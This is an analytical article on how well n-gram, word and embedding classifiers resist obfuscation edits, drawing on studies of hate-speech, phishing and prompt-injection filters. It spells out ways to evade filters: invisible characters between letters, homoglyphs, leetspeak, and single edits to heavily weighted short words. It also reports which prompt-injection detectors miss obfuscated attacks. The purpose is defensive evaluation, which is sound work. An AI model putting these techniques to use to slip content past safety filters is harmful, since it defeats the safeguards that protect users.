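It can't exceed the sum of the absolute weights of all the n-grams that changed. With W as the largest absolute weight of any n-gram, k edits give

|s′ − s| ≤ 2nkW,

because each edit removes at most n n-grams and adds at most n. Ryšavý and Železný (2017), in *Estimating Sequence Similarity from Read Sets for Clustering Next-Generation Sequencing data*, prove the trigram case for DNA sequences. A substitution changes the counts by at most 6 in total, and an insertion or deletion by at most 5. *Approximate string-matching and the q-gram distance* applies the same relation in reverse, using differences in n-gram counts to calculate a minimum for the number of edits between two texts.

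The inequality implies that a text flagged by a filter with margin s stays flagged unless it receives more than s/(2nW) edits. With a margin of 1.0, trigrams and a largest weight of 0.05, changing the verdict takes at least four edits, whichever edits are chosen. With a largest weight of 0.5, one edit may be enough. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the evidence is spread over many n-grams.

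An embedding-based classifier has no similarly simple limit, because one edit can change the vectors of all the words in the text. If the embedding has length 1, the score can't change by more than 2‖w‖, but that is the full range of possible scores, so it doesn't rule out any verdict.

The effect of new n-grams depends on the edit. The typo "invoce" creates "voc" and "oce", which also occur in "advocate" and "process" and have their own learned weights, positive or negative. A trigram that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters rarely occurs in clean English training texts. Without a training occurrence, it has no position in the vector and scikit-learn ignores it, so a homoglyph usually removes known n-grams without adding any. Some programs save memory by hashing, which assigns every possible n-gram to one of a fixed number of positions. An unseen n-gram may then share a position with a familiar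 one and receive its weight.

### How survival falls as edits increase

The limit on the score covers the worst case. To estimate the average effect of random edits, suppose that each character changes independently with probability p. An n-gram survives only if none of its n characters changes, which has the probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

*The Statistics of k-mers from a Sequence Undergoing a Simple Mutation Process* (Blanca, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studies this model for DNA. It assumes that no n-gram occurs twice in the original and that a change never produces an n-gram found elsewhere in it. Ordinary text breaks both assumptions because n-grams such as "the" and "ing" are common. If a change destroys one copy of an n-gram but leaves another, a classifier that records only whether the n-gram is present still detects it, so the formula slightly overestimates the loss of common n-grams.

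| Characters changed | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | Whole seven-letter word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% | 70% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% | 48% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% | 21% |
| 30% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The last column uses the same formula with n = 7, because a seven-letter word survives only if all seven letters do. A three-letter word such as "pay" survives as often as a trigram. The advantage of trigrams over word features therefore comes from longer words, which tend to be more informative about a message's subject.

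A long word also contains several trigrams, and some can survive when the whole word doesn't. When 10% of characters change, at least one of the five trigrams in "invoice" survives 97% of the time, about twice as often as the whole word. At 30%, at least one survives 72% of the time, about nine times as often as the word. But a single surviving trigram may not carry enough weight to affect the classification.

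The percentages are averages, and short texts vary around them. In the 100-character text, 71 of the 98 trigrams survive a 10% error rate on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The number varies this much because neighbouring n-grams share characters and often disappear together. In an example from Blanca and colleagues, five changed letters in a sequence of 40 destroy 21 of its 36 runs of five letters. Without overlap, they would have destroyed 25.

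*Incorporating indel channels into average-case analysis of seed-chain-extend*, a 2025 paper on DNA matching, uses separate rates for insertions (θᵢ), deletions (θ_d) and substitutions (θₛ). In its formula, an n-gram survives with probability ((1 − θᵢ)(1 − θ_d)(1 − θₛ))ⁿ. If each rate is 5%, a trigram survives 63% of the time.

### The score drifts towards the bias term

As n-grams disappear and the new ones count for nothing, the score moves towards b, the constant that the classifier adds to every text. If a share f of the n-grams survives, and the edits hit strong and weak evidence alike, the new score is on average

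s′ ≈ b + f(s − b).

TF-IDF vectors often reduce this decline. By default, scikit-learn rescales each vector to length 1, so when some n-grams disappear, the entries for the others grow. If a text has m equally weighted n-grams, each has an entry of 1/√m. If only a fraction f of them remain, each remaining entry is 1/√(fm). The remaining n-grams then contribute √f times the original sum, rather than f times.

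This difference can determine whether the filter flags a message. If the bias, which includes the threshold as before, is −1.0 and the n-grams of a clean billing message add 2.0, the message scores 1.0. The filter flags any score of 0 or higher, so it flags this message.

| Edits and n-gram length | Share surviving | Score with raw counts | Score with unit-length vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
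| 10%, n = 3 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 30%, n = 3 | 34% | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30%, n = 5 | 17% | −0.66 | −0.18 |

If no known n-gram is left, the vector contains only zeros and the score is b. The filter then flags every such text, including harmless ones, if b is positive, and flags none if b is negative.

### Edits that leave no n-gram intact

Random edits destroy fewer n-grams than evenly spaced ones. Changing every third character of a 100-character text takes 33 edits and destroys all 98 trigrams, whereas random edits at the same rate leave about 30% of them intact. The worst-case guarantee allows for evenly spaced edits. Jokinen and Ukkonen show that at least one n-gram is certain to survive only while n is smaller than (L + 1)/(k + 1), where L is the length of the text and k is the number of edits. *Going From Molecules to Genomic Variations to Scientific Discovery* (2022), which describes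 the same count as a quick filter for comparing DNA, calls the method robust for only a small number of edits.

Visible typos at that density would make a message hard to read, which limits how many a sender can use. Invisible characters have no such limit. Putting one in each of the six gaps between the letters of "invoice" produces i□n□v□o□i□c□e, where □ marks an invisible character. The word may look unchanged on screen, but every original n-gram of two or more letters is broken. Only single-letter counts remain, and they are of little use for identifying a message's subject. Filling every second gap is enough to break all the original trigrams. Removing the invisible characters before extracting n-grams restores the original ones.

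Ordinary spaces and punctuation can have the same effect. Augsten compares two ways of writing a telephone number, +39-06-46-74-22 and (39 06 467422), which contain the same digits in the same order but have no trigram in common. Spacing out the letters of a word, as in "i n v o i c e", also destroys all its n-grams. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, argues that character n-grams still detect spaced-out words because the spacing leaves recognisable traces. But those traces are new n-grams such as "i n", which help only if the training texts contained similar spacing.

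Scrambling a word's letters can also change its n-grams while leaving it readable to people. For example, "absolute" and "alusobte" share no trigram within the word. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) studies a representation that avoids this problem by keeping the first and last letters in place and sorting the others alphabetically, so both spellings become "ablostue". The method also merges real words such as "form" and "from", but only 1,372 of about 1.09 million different words in a large British collection share their sorted form with another. It doesn't protect against wrong or foreign letters, because they change the sorted form too.

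### Short words with large weights

A classifier can fail after a single edit if its score depends on a short word. A word of m letters, padded with a space on each side, has m trigrams, and an edit near its middle destroys up to three of them.

| Word | Trigrams, including edges | Left after one edit near the middle |
|---|---|---|
| fee | 3 | 0 |
| bill | 4 | 1 |
| invoice | 7 | 4 |
| outstanding | 11 | 8 |

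For "fee", character trigrams are no better than a word feature. If its trigrams contribute 1.5 to a message's score and the margin is 1.0, changing the second letter is enough to get the message past the filter without any other change to the text, unless the new trigrams have positive weights. TF-IDF may make this worse because it gives more weight to rare n-grams, which often mark the target class.

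Such a weakness is at least easy to find in a linear classifier, because its developers can list the weights and calculate which edit would lower a given score most. Anyone else who obtains the weights can do the same.

### Why classifiers mix several lengths

The survival formula gives higher values for small n, but short n-grams carry less information. Twenty-six letters allow 676 2-grams, 17,576 3-grams and about 11.9 million 5-grams. The 3-gram "ice" appears in many words, but "nvoic" almost always comes from "invoice" or a related form.

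*Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) measured the value of longer n-grams on clean text by building word vectors from n-grams and comparing the similarities between those vectors with human ratings. For rare English words, the correlation was 0.41 with only 2-grams, 0.44 with only 3-grams, and 0.48 with n-grams of three to six characters. The best range differed between languages and tasks. German benefited especially from long n-grams because it joins several words into one.

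Mixing lengths lets a classifier use specific long n-grams when the text is clean and fall back on short ones when it isn't. But changing one letter in the middle of a short word can still remove most of its n-grams. With lengths three to five, "invoice" has twelve n-grams. Changing the last letter leaves nine of them, but changing the "o" leaves only "inv" and "ice", because every 4-gram and 5-gram in the word includes that letter.

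Mixing n-gram lengths from 3 to 5 also weakens the worst-case guarantee. One substitution can remove 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 n-grams and add another 12, so the score can change by up to 24W, compared with 6W for trigrams alone. If the classifier learns smaller weights because it spreads them over more features, the limit rises less than fourfold. But training on clean text doesn't teach the classifier to prefer short n-grams that would survive an edit over long ones that wouldn't.

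### Rewording defeats surface features

Character n-grams describe spelling, so their stability depends on the sender keeping the same words. "Please pay the attached invoice" and "The bill is due this week" have 17 and 8 different trigrams within words, but share only "the", which is unrelated to billing. The cosine similarity of their count vectors is 0.09. Dozens of character edits separate the sentences, so the limit on how much the score can change is too loose to be useful.

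The filter will still catch the second sentence if it learned from its training texts that "bill" and "due" are signs of billing mail. It can't infer this from examples containing "invoice", whereas an embedding model can if it has learned from other texts that the words are related. An n-gram classifier would therefore tend to handle a few homoglyphs better than new wording, the opposite of the RoBERTa-based detector in the previous section.

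Meaning can also change while the n-grams stay the same. "The buyer owes the seller" and "the seller owes the buyer" contain the same n-grams within words. According to the scikit-learn documentation, such counts destroy most of a document's internal structure and most of the meaning that structure carries. This loss matters little if certain words are enough to identify the target class, but a great deal if the filter must distinguish a threat from a report of one.

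### fastText: word vectors built from n-grams

fastText, the method that Bojanowski and colleagues introduced, combines features of both designs. It learns a vector for each character n-gram of three to six characters and represents a word by adding up the vectors of its n-grams, plus one for the word itself. Training adjusts the vectors so that they predict which words occur nearby. The method marks the start and end of each word, so it processes "invoice" as "<invoice>", which has 22 n-grams.

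Older methods such as word2vec's skip-gram model have one vector per word and none for a spelling that was absent from training. fastText can build a vector for any spelling from its n-grams. If a Cyrillic "о" replaces the Latin one, the following six of the 22 survive:

- four trigrams: "<in", "inv", "ice" and "ce>"
- two 4-grams: "<inv" and "ice>"

The altered word therefore still shares some n-grams with the clean one, but it loses the other 16 and the vector for the whole word. The new n-grams also affect the result, because fastText hashes all n-grams to two million positions and some of the new ones may share a position with unrelated n-grams. A later version in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) adds the word's own vector to the average of its n-gram vectors instead of their sum, so losing the word's own vector probably matters more.

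Part of the limit on the score carries over. Suppose that a filter averages the fastText vectors of a message's N words and applies a linear classifier with weights w. If z_g is the vector of n-gram g, the score is

s = b + (1/N) Σ w·z_g,

where the sum covers all the n-grams in the message and each known word's own vector. Every n-gram has a fixed effective weight w·z_g, as in a classifier that counts n-grams. There is no attention, so an edit to "invoice" leaves the vectors of "pay" and "Friday" unchanged. If the filter also rescales the average to length 1, the edit can still change their share of the result.

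Unlike n-gram counts, these vectors can also connect words with different spellings. In an example from Bojanowski and colleagues, "restaurants" is among the nearest neighbours of "eateries", although the words share no trigram. The older skip-gram model finds the same neighbour, so this ability comes from training on context, not from the n-grams. A misspelling that never occurred in training benefits only to the extent that the n-grams it still shares with the correct spelling carry the word's meaning.

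Some character n-grams contribute more to a word's vector than others. When Bojanowski and colleagues removed one n-gram at a time, those whose removal changed the vector most were often the meaningful parts of the word, such as "fish" in "starfish" and "polite" in "politeness". Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, therefore suspected that fastText would handle errors inside those parts badly. In their word-similarity tests, fastText was a good baseline for misspellings with few edits, but with more edits it did worse than their own method, which adds a training objective that moves the vectors of known misspellings closer to that of the correct word.

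Edizel and colleagues also tested a system that labels each word's part of speech. With fastText vectors and clean training text, its F1 fell from 94.3 out of 100 on clean sentences to 30.5 when every word was misspelt. Their own vectors raised the lower score to 32.6 at best. Few real messages are so badly misspelt, and a filter only has to classify the message as a whole. Even so, n-gram vectors evidently don't make a system robust when every word contains an error.

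fastText isn't always better than one vector per word for unusual spellings either. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2020 comparison by Nguyen and Grieve in which skip-gram did better on most tests of word vectors, while fastText had the advantage when characters were missing. A likely reason is that a common variant such as "sooorry" occurs often enough in informal text for skip-gram to learn a good vector for it directly. A sender can produce spellings that no training text contains, and skip-gram then has no vector at all.

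## Which features hold up better in direct tests?

Tests on classifiers mostly support the prediction that character n-grams hold up better than whole words against character edits. The evidence on transformers is mixed. In one study, multilingual transformers kept most of their performance on the kind of text where word-counting classifiers failed. In another, a character n-gram classifier caught more than twice as many attacks as a transformer did. Neither study gave both kinds of classifier the same training data and the same edits, so the features are only one possible reason for the differences.

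### Character n-grams and whole words

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers, none of them transformers, and edited the hateful posts in their test sets. Two of the classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, count runs of one to five characters. The other five use whole words. One is a logistic regression on runs of one to three words, and four are neural networks of older types (CNN+GRU and LSTM) that look up one vector per word.

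The researchers made four kinds of character edit:

- Typos swapped two inner letters in words of four letters or more.
- Leetspeak replaced letters with digits of similar shape, so that "invoice" became "1nv01c3".
- Added spaces split each content word in two.
- Removed spaces joined the whole post into one string.

The table gives the F1 score for the hateful class.

| Features and classifier | Training data | Clean | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces removed |
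|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Characters, neural network | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Words, logistic regression | Tweets, set 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Words, CNN+GRU | Tweets, set 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Words, CNN+GRU | Tweets, set 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
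| Words, CNN+GRU | Tweets, set 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Words, LSTM | Tweets, set 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Character models lost 20% to 27% of their F1 on text with typos, and word models lost 28% to 67%, so the best word model lost only slightly more than the weaker character model. The gap was much wider with leetspeak, where character models lost 19% to 21% and word models lost 73% to 100%.

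The word models fail because an altered word usually becomes an "unknown" token. Removing the spaces turns the entire post into a single unknown word, so its classification depends on how the model treats that token. The character models lost about a quarter of their F1 in that case, probably because removing the spaces destroys every n-gram that marks the start or end of a word. Splitting a word adds such n-grams and leaves most of the others intact.

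The small effect of leetspeak on the character models is harder to explain, because "1nv01c3" contains none of the trigrams in "invoice", but it keeps the pair "nv" and three single letters, which these models also count. The Wikipedia comments may also have contained enough unaltered words to compensate for the altered ones.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word models on tweets. The comments are about four times as long on average, so more evidence remains after an edit. Training data clearly affects the result, since the same CNN+GRU network lost 43% of its F1 to added spaces with one set of tweets and 88% with another. Gröndahl and colleagues also trained the character models on tweets, and on two of the three sets these models did about as well on clean text as the neural networks. But they tested only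 the seven original combinations of model and training data on perturbed text, so those tests include no character model and word model that differ only in their features.

Still, the training data probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Across three sets of tweets and three model designs, all five word models lost at least 73% to leetspeak, while the character models lost about a fifth. The difference is also in the direction expected from the n-gram arithmetic.

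The character models' advantage doesn't extend to edits that leave the original words unchanged. When the researchers added 10 to 50 harmless words to the end of each hateful post, the character models' F1 fell to between 0.47 and 0.50, lower than under any of the character edits. Removing all spaces and adding the word "love" reduced F1 to 0.01 or less for every word model and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character models.

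The ranking can change when edits are chosen to mislead a particular classifier, which these were not. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) tested neural networks against misspellings selected to do the most harm, and found that models working with characters or parts of words were more vulnerable than models working with whole words. An attacker has more options against a character model because each edit produces a different input, while an edit to a word model's input usually just makes a word unknown. A single well-chosen swap of two letters lowered BERT's accuracy on a sentiment classification task from 90.3% to 64.1%.

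This result concerns neural networks, not classifiers that count character n-grams. An attacker can also choose from many edits against a linear n-gram classifier, but each edit can still move the score only by a limited amount.

### The same edits on an embedding-based filter

*Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (Wunderlin, 2022) repeated the experiment in German with two newer systems, using the original code where possible. One system, HateMonitors, is an embedding-based classifier. It computes one embedding with a multilingual BERT model and another with LASER, a multilingual sentence encoder from Facebook, and joins them into a list of 1,792 numbers. A gradient-boosted model, which combines many decision trees, then classifies the text from this list. The other system is Perspective, a commercial filter from Google and Jigsaw whose current design is largely secret.

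The test set had 2,550 posts from social media and a newspaper's website, 213 of them hate speech. The next table compares the relative loss of F1 with the losses in the 2018 study.

| Edit | Character n-grams, 2018 | Whole words, 2018 | HateMonitors, 2022 | Perspective, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 20–27% | 28–67% | 33% | 30% |
| Leetspeak | 19–21% | 73–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spaces added | 0% | 40–91% | 63% | 38% |
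| Spaces removed | 25–28% | 98–100% | 93% | 52% |

Both German systems lost more performance than the character models did under every edit, and HateMonitors did about as badly as the older word models. Its BERT embeddings are built from parts of words, so an unfamiliar spelling doesn't have to become an unknown token, but this gave it little protection.

The columns come from different languages, datasets and years, and the German systems were weak even before the edits. Perspective had an F1 of 0.344 on clean text. HateMonitors correctly identified only one hateful post under its "hate" label, so Wunderlin also counted its "offensive" label, which raised the F1 to 0.249. Wunderlin couldn't reproduce the LASER embeddings exactly. The German test didn't include a character n-gram classifier, so it shows that embeddings can fail badly under these edits but not that n-grams would have done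 better on the same posts.

Some of the failures may have little to do with embeddings. HateMonitors replaces numbers with the word "number" before computing anything. If that step also applies to digits inside words, it would make leetspeak even less readable. Perspective gave exactly the same score to 1,155 of the leetspeak posts and to 1,655 posts in another test that put spaces between all the letters. Wunderlin suspects that this score is a default the system returns when it can't interpret a text.

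Changes in individual verdicts show more than F1 does. HateMonitors had flagged 454 of the clean posts, rightly or wrongly.

| Edit | Flagged posts no longer flagged | Unflagged posts newly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 58% | 22% |
| Spaces added | 87% | 7% |
| Spaces removed | 98% | 1% |

Typos moved verdicts in both directions, and the number of flagged posts rose from 454 to 649. Part of the drop in F1 therefore came from false positives rather than evasion. Spacing changes moved nearly all the verdicts towards harmless, as would happen if the embeddings all shifted in the same direction.

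All these edits alter most of the words in a post, which is much more than people usually do. Wunderlin tried lighter versions on one post that Perspective had scored at 0.951, above the flagging threshold of 0.65. Changing one letter in each of two words raised the score to 0.966. Putting digits in three words lowered it to 0.609, and putting them in nearly every word lowered it to 0.331. Wunderlin writes that only the heaviest version fell below the threshold, but 0.609 is below 0.65 too. Typos never brought the same post under the threshold, and the version with more typos scored higher than the one with fewer. A single post can't establish a pattern, but these scores suggest that results for heavy edits are a poor guide to results for light ones.

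Wunderlin describes a test in which Perspective's makers measured how the density of character replacements affected a newer English model. The model's AUROC fell roughly linearly, from 0.861 on clean comments to 0.587 when each character had a 50% chance of being replaced. At that point, it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance.

Filters can also improve between studies. In 2018, removing the spaces and adding "love" brought Perspective's toxicity score below 0.40 for all nine English example sentences. When Wunderlin repeated this in 2022, only one of the nine scored below 0.40.

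### Word features and transformers

Contrary to the 2018 results, the simpler features did far worse in the phishing study by Chiuseni and colleagues, published in August 2026. All five of its classifiers learned from the same 27,037 text messages, 356 of them malicious. Random Forest and XGBoost, two methods based on decision trees, used TF-IDF counts. CNN+BiLSTM is a neural network that works with whole words, and mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are multilingual transformers.

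The character edits mixed homoglyphs, zero-width characters and deliberate misspellings at three intensities. The table shows the relative loss of F1, and its last column shows the loss from heavy changes to spacing and punctuation.

| Classifier | Clean F1 | Character edits, low | Medium | High | Spacing, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest, TF-IDF | 0.941 | 6% | 54% | 95% | 89% |
| XGBoost, TF-IDF | 0.895 | 3% | 46% | 99% | 91% |
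| CNN+BiLSTM, whole words | 0.897 | 2% | 3% | 49% | 72% |
| mBERT | 0.943 | 5% | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 1% | 4% | 23% | 35% |

At low intensity the two groups can't be told apart, and the TF-IDF classifiers fail only when the edits become dense. This is expected of word features, because a message with one misspelt word still has many others in the classifier's vocabulary, and almost none are left only once most of the important words have changed.

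The TF-IDF results probably concern word features. The paper's wording varies, but the researchers propose adding character n-grams as a defence they haven't tested, which would make little sense if the classifiers already used them. The 95% and 99% figures therefore don't contradict the 2018 finding that character n-grams hold up better.

Whole-word features can't be the only cause of the TF-IDF classifiers' collapse, because CNN+BiLSTM also depends on them. Under the same generic edits at medium intensity, it lost 3%, compared with 46% and 54% for those classifiers. Classifiers can therefore differ as much within one type of unit as between types. Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that CNN+BiLSTM uses the order of the remaining words to make up for the altered ones.

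The two groups also faced different attacks. The first three classifiers faced generic edits, while the transformers faced edits to the 3, 6 or 10 tokens with the most attention. "High intensity" doesn't mean the same amount of change in both groups, so the generic edits may have altered far more of each message. The preliminary test in which generic edits reduced the transformers' performance by less than 3% is a fairer comparison. The gap between TF-IDF and transformers is therefore larger under the same kind of attack than in the table, although the paper gives no detailed figures for this test.

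Tokenizers may explain part of the transformers' resistance. mBERT's tokenizer normally deletes zero-width characters, so inserting them would leave its input unchanged but could make a word unrecognisable to a word-based classifier. The study doesn't separate zero-width characters from homoglyphs and misspellings, so we can't tell from it how much this contributed.

With only about 71 malicious test messages, small differences such as the one between mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are uncertain. Chance can't explain the near-total failures, but XGBoost's F1 of 0.011 is odd, because a classifier that caught just one of 71 malicious messages and raised no false alarms would score 0.028. Either XGBoost also flagged about 110 harmless messages, or the perturbed test set had more than 71 malicious messages. The study's significance test doesn't resolve these questions, because it treats nine results from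 the simpler classifiers and six from the transformers as independent, although each classifier contributes three of them.

Shire and Kim (September 2026) also compared word TF-IDF with transformers and found almost no difference. Their benchmark, *PIDS-Bench*, tests filters for prompt injection. They trained three classifiers on the same 27,093 prompts and tested all three on 405 attacks that used leetspeak, homoglyphs or zero-width characters. The TF-IDF classifier used single words and word pairs.

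| Classifier | Recall on obfuscated attacks | Attacks missed, of 405 | False-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 96.5% | 14 | 5.1% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 5 | 2.5% |
| DeBERTa | 98.7% | 5 | 1.2% |

The transformers did slightly better than their missed attacks alone indicate, because they also flagged fewer harmless prompts than the TF-IDF classifier. At the transformers' false-positive rate, the TF-IDF classifier would probably have missed more than 14 attacks.

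The word features have high recall at least partly because the training prompts already contained the same kinds of edit, so the classifier could learn an altered spelling as a separate word. If "1nv01c3" appears in enough training texts of the target class, it becomes as good a signal as "invoice". Shire and Kim therefore describe the test as one of sensitivity to known perturbations, and it doesn't show how any of the three would handle a new kind of edit.

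It is also unclear whether these 405 attacks are harder than others. Shire and Kim ran four existing detectors they hadn't trained, and three caught a larger share of the obfuscated attacks than of all test attacks.

| Detector | Recall, all test attacks | Recall, obfuscated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.0% | 48.4% |

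The obfuscated attacks may have been more obvious to begin with, or the unusual characters may themselves have triggered the detectors. The detectors weren't tested on clean versions of the same 405 prompts, so the recall figures don't show which explanation is right or how much performance any detector lost to the edits.

Word features also did well in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a study of fraudulent business email. Without converting homoglyphs back to ordinary letters, word TF-IDF with logistic regression caught 98.9% of the fraudulent messages that contained them. CatBoost, a decision-tree method using hand-built features, caught 50.7%. Word features probably held up because the emails still had plenty of unaltered words. The paper suggests instead that single-character substitutions have less effect on word n-grams, but a substitution removes the whole word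 from a word-based vector.

Word TF-IDF thus lost nearly all of its performance in one study and almost none in two others. The density of the edits and the classifier's earlier exposure to them seem to matter at least as much as whether it uses words or embeddings.

### Character n-grams and a transformer

In March 2026, Corll tested a linear classifier that uses runs of three to five characters as features against Prompt Guard 2, a small transformer from Meta with 22 million parameters. The test set had 248 prompt injections and 276 harmless prompts. The linear classifier was trained on 5,000 examples selected with a method called Mirror, which pairs each type of attack with harmless texts of similar language, length and format so that the classifier can't rely on differences in these properties.

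| | Character n-grams | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 44.4% |
| Attacks missed, of 248 | 10 | 138 |
| False-positive rate | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| F1 | 0.921 | 0.591 |

The difference in recall is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure robustness to character edits. Obfuscation is one of eight attack types in the test, and Corll reports no separate recall for it. Both systems also received text that an earlier stage had cleaned, so any unusual characters removed at that stage could not affect either system.

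The difference more likely comes from training. The n-gram classifier was trained on examples selected for this task, while Prompt Guard 2 ran as Meta had released it. The PIDS-Bench results support this explanation. A larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of all test attacks there, and obfuscation lowered its recall by less than five points, so it evidently misses most attacks in such collections whether or not they are disguised.

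Corll's experiments also show how much the training data can affect performance when the features stay the same. On an earlier test set, the same type of classifier reached an F1 of 0.837 when all of its training data was paired and 0.788 when none of it was. Corll didn't train a transformer on the paired examples, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from character n-grams.

Corll reports that in early experiments, word n-grams worked well for attacks that assign the model a role but missed obfuscated attacks, which character n-grams caught. Corll gives no figures for this, so it is an informal observation from development.

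The n-gram classifier has high recall, but it also flags many difficult harmless texts. Corll collected 2,386 documents about security, such as reports that quote attacks to discuss them. The n-gram classifier flagged 51.9% of these, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. With a stricter threshold, the n-gram classifier's rate fell to 12.3%, but Corll doesn't report how many attacks it still caught at that setting, so there is no published comparison of the two systems at the same false-positive rate.

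Classifiers that don't use character n-grams have this weakness too. Shire and Kim trained a word TF-IDF classifier and two transformers, and each flagged between 38% and 47% of a similar set of 1,472 harmless prompts. The TF-IDF classifier's rate was between those of the two transformers. Texts that mention attacks share much of their vocabulary with real attacks, and all three classifiers seem to have learned to treat that vocabulary as a warning sign.

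PromptScreen, a different filter, is less clear evidence for simple features than it might appear. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* that its TF-IDF classifier was 93.4% accurate on more than 2,000 test prompts. They call the classifier semantic, but its features are weighted word counts. It lowercases the text, keeps only tokens made up of letters, removes common words and reduces the rest to their dictionary forms before weighting them.

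The paper's other figures are easy to misread because it treats "harmless" as the positive class. Its specificity of 96.5% is the share of attacks that the filter blocked, and its sensitivity of 87.0% is the share of harmless prompts that it let through. The filter therefore blocked 13.0% of harmless prompts, although the paper says that it rarely misclassifies them. By the same definition, ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model used for comparison, blocked only 4.6% of the attacks. The paper describes ShieldGemma as blocking most inputs, but the figures mean that it let most of them through.

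Rao and colleagues write that the TF-IDF classifier is robust to many forms of obfuscation, but they didn't test this on perturbed prompts. The classifier's preprocessing could even make some edits more effective. For example, it keeps only words made entirely of letters, so it would delete "inv0ice" because of the digit.

### What the studies compared

No published test appears to compare character n-grams with sentence embeddings on text containing variation selectors. None of the studies in this section reports separate results for variation selectors, and those that used invisible characters used zero-width ones.

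Results for zero-width characters don't show how classifiers would handle variation selectors, because some tokenizers, such as cased BERT's, delete zero-width characters but keep the selectors. Uncased BERT's tokenizer deletes both, so the model would be unaffected by any number of selectors, while a character n-gram classifier without a cleaning step would lose matching n-grams with each one added. If the embedding model's tokenizer keeps selectors, the n-gram classifier could do better. A test with only one embedding model would therefore be better evidence about its tokenizer than about embeddings in general.

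A fair test would train both classifiers on the same clean texts and set their thresholds to the same false-positive rate. It would then test both on the same perturbed copies, varying the number of selectors per message and including perturbed harmless texts. Each study so far meets only some of these conditions.

| Study | Features compared | Same training data | Same edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
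| Gröndahl and colleagues | Character n-grams and whole words | No | Yes | F1 loss of 0–28% for characters, 28–100% for words |
| Wunderlin | BERT and LASER embeddings, and a commercial filter | No | Yes | F1 loss of 33–100% for embeddings, 30–100% for the commercial filter |
| Chiuseni and colleagues | TF-IDF, probably of words, and transformers | Yes | No | F1 loss of 95–99% for TF-IDF, 15–23% for transformers, under heavy character edits |
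| Shire and Kim | Word TF-IDF and transformers | Yes, including the edits | Yes | Recall of 96.5% for TF-IDF, 98.7–98.8% for transformers |
| Corll | Character n-grams and a transformer | No | No separate test of edits | Recall of 96.0% for n-grams, 44.4% for the transformer |
| Rao and colleagues | Word TF-IDF and a moderation model | No | No test of edits | 96.5% of attacks blocked by TF-IDF, 4.6% by the moderation model |

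## How much does cleaning the text first help?

Most of the classifiers in these tests received the perturbed text as it was. A filter can instead clean a message first, undoing as many edits as possible, and then classify the result. If x is a clean message, x′ a perturbed copy and c the cleaning program, the best outcome is

c(x′) = c(x).

If cleaning turns the original and edited messages into the same text, any classifier that reads only the cleaned text gives both the same label. This applies to classifiers based on embeddings and those based on character n-grams, so neither type is more robust to that edit than the other. Edits that cleaning doesn't remove affect each classifier as they would without cleaning.

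Cleaning also changes some messages that nobody has tampered with. Developers therefore need to clean the training texts with the same program, so that the classifier learns from the kind of text it will later receive.

### A cleaning sequence

A full sequence has four steps:

1. Delete invisible characters that the text doesn't need.
2. Fold homoglyphs, which means replacing each look-alike with the letter it imitates.
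3. Repair spacing, by joining spaced-out letters and removing separators such as the hyphens in "i-n-v-o-i-c-e".
4. Correct spelling.

Suppose the billing message contains "i n v о□ c e", with spaces between the letters, a Cyrillic "о", a variation selector (□) after it and the second "i" missing. Unicode's own operations can remove the selector and replace many lookalike letters, but joining the separated letters and restoring the missing "i" require some knowledge of words.

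| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Received | i n v о□ c e |
| Invisible characters deleted | i n v о c e |
| Homoglyphs folded | i n v o c e |
| Spacing repaired | invoce |
| Spelling corrected | invoice |

Most messages contain simpler edits, which a single step can repair.

| Form of "invoice" | Step that restores it |
|---|---|
| Variation selector, zero-width space or tag character after the "o" | Invisible characters |
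| Cyrillic "о" or full-width letter | Homoglyphs |
| i n v o i c e | Spacing |
| in voice | Spacing, with help from context |
| invoce, invocie, invóice, invo1ce | Spelling |

"In voice" is hard to correct because both parts are real words, so the program has to detect that "the attached in voice" makes less sense than "the attached invoice". Digits are easier to treat as spelling errors than as homoglyphs because 1 stands for "i" in "invo1ce" but for "l" in "bi11", and only a dictionary lookup can show which letter is meant.

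### Why the order matters

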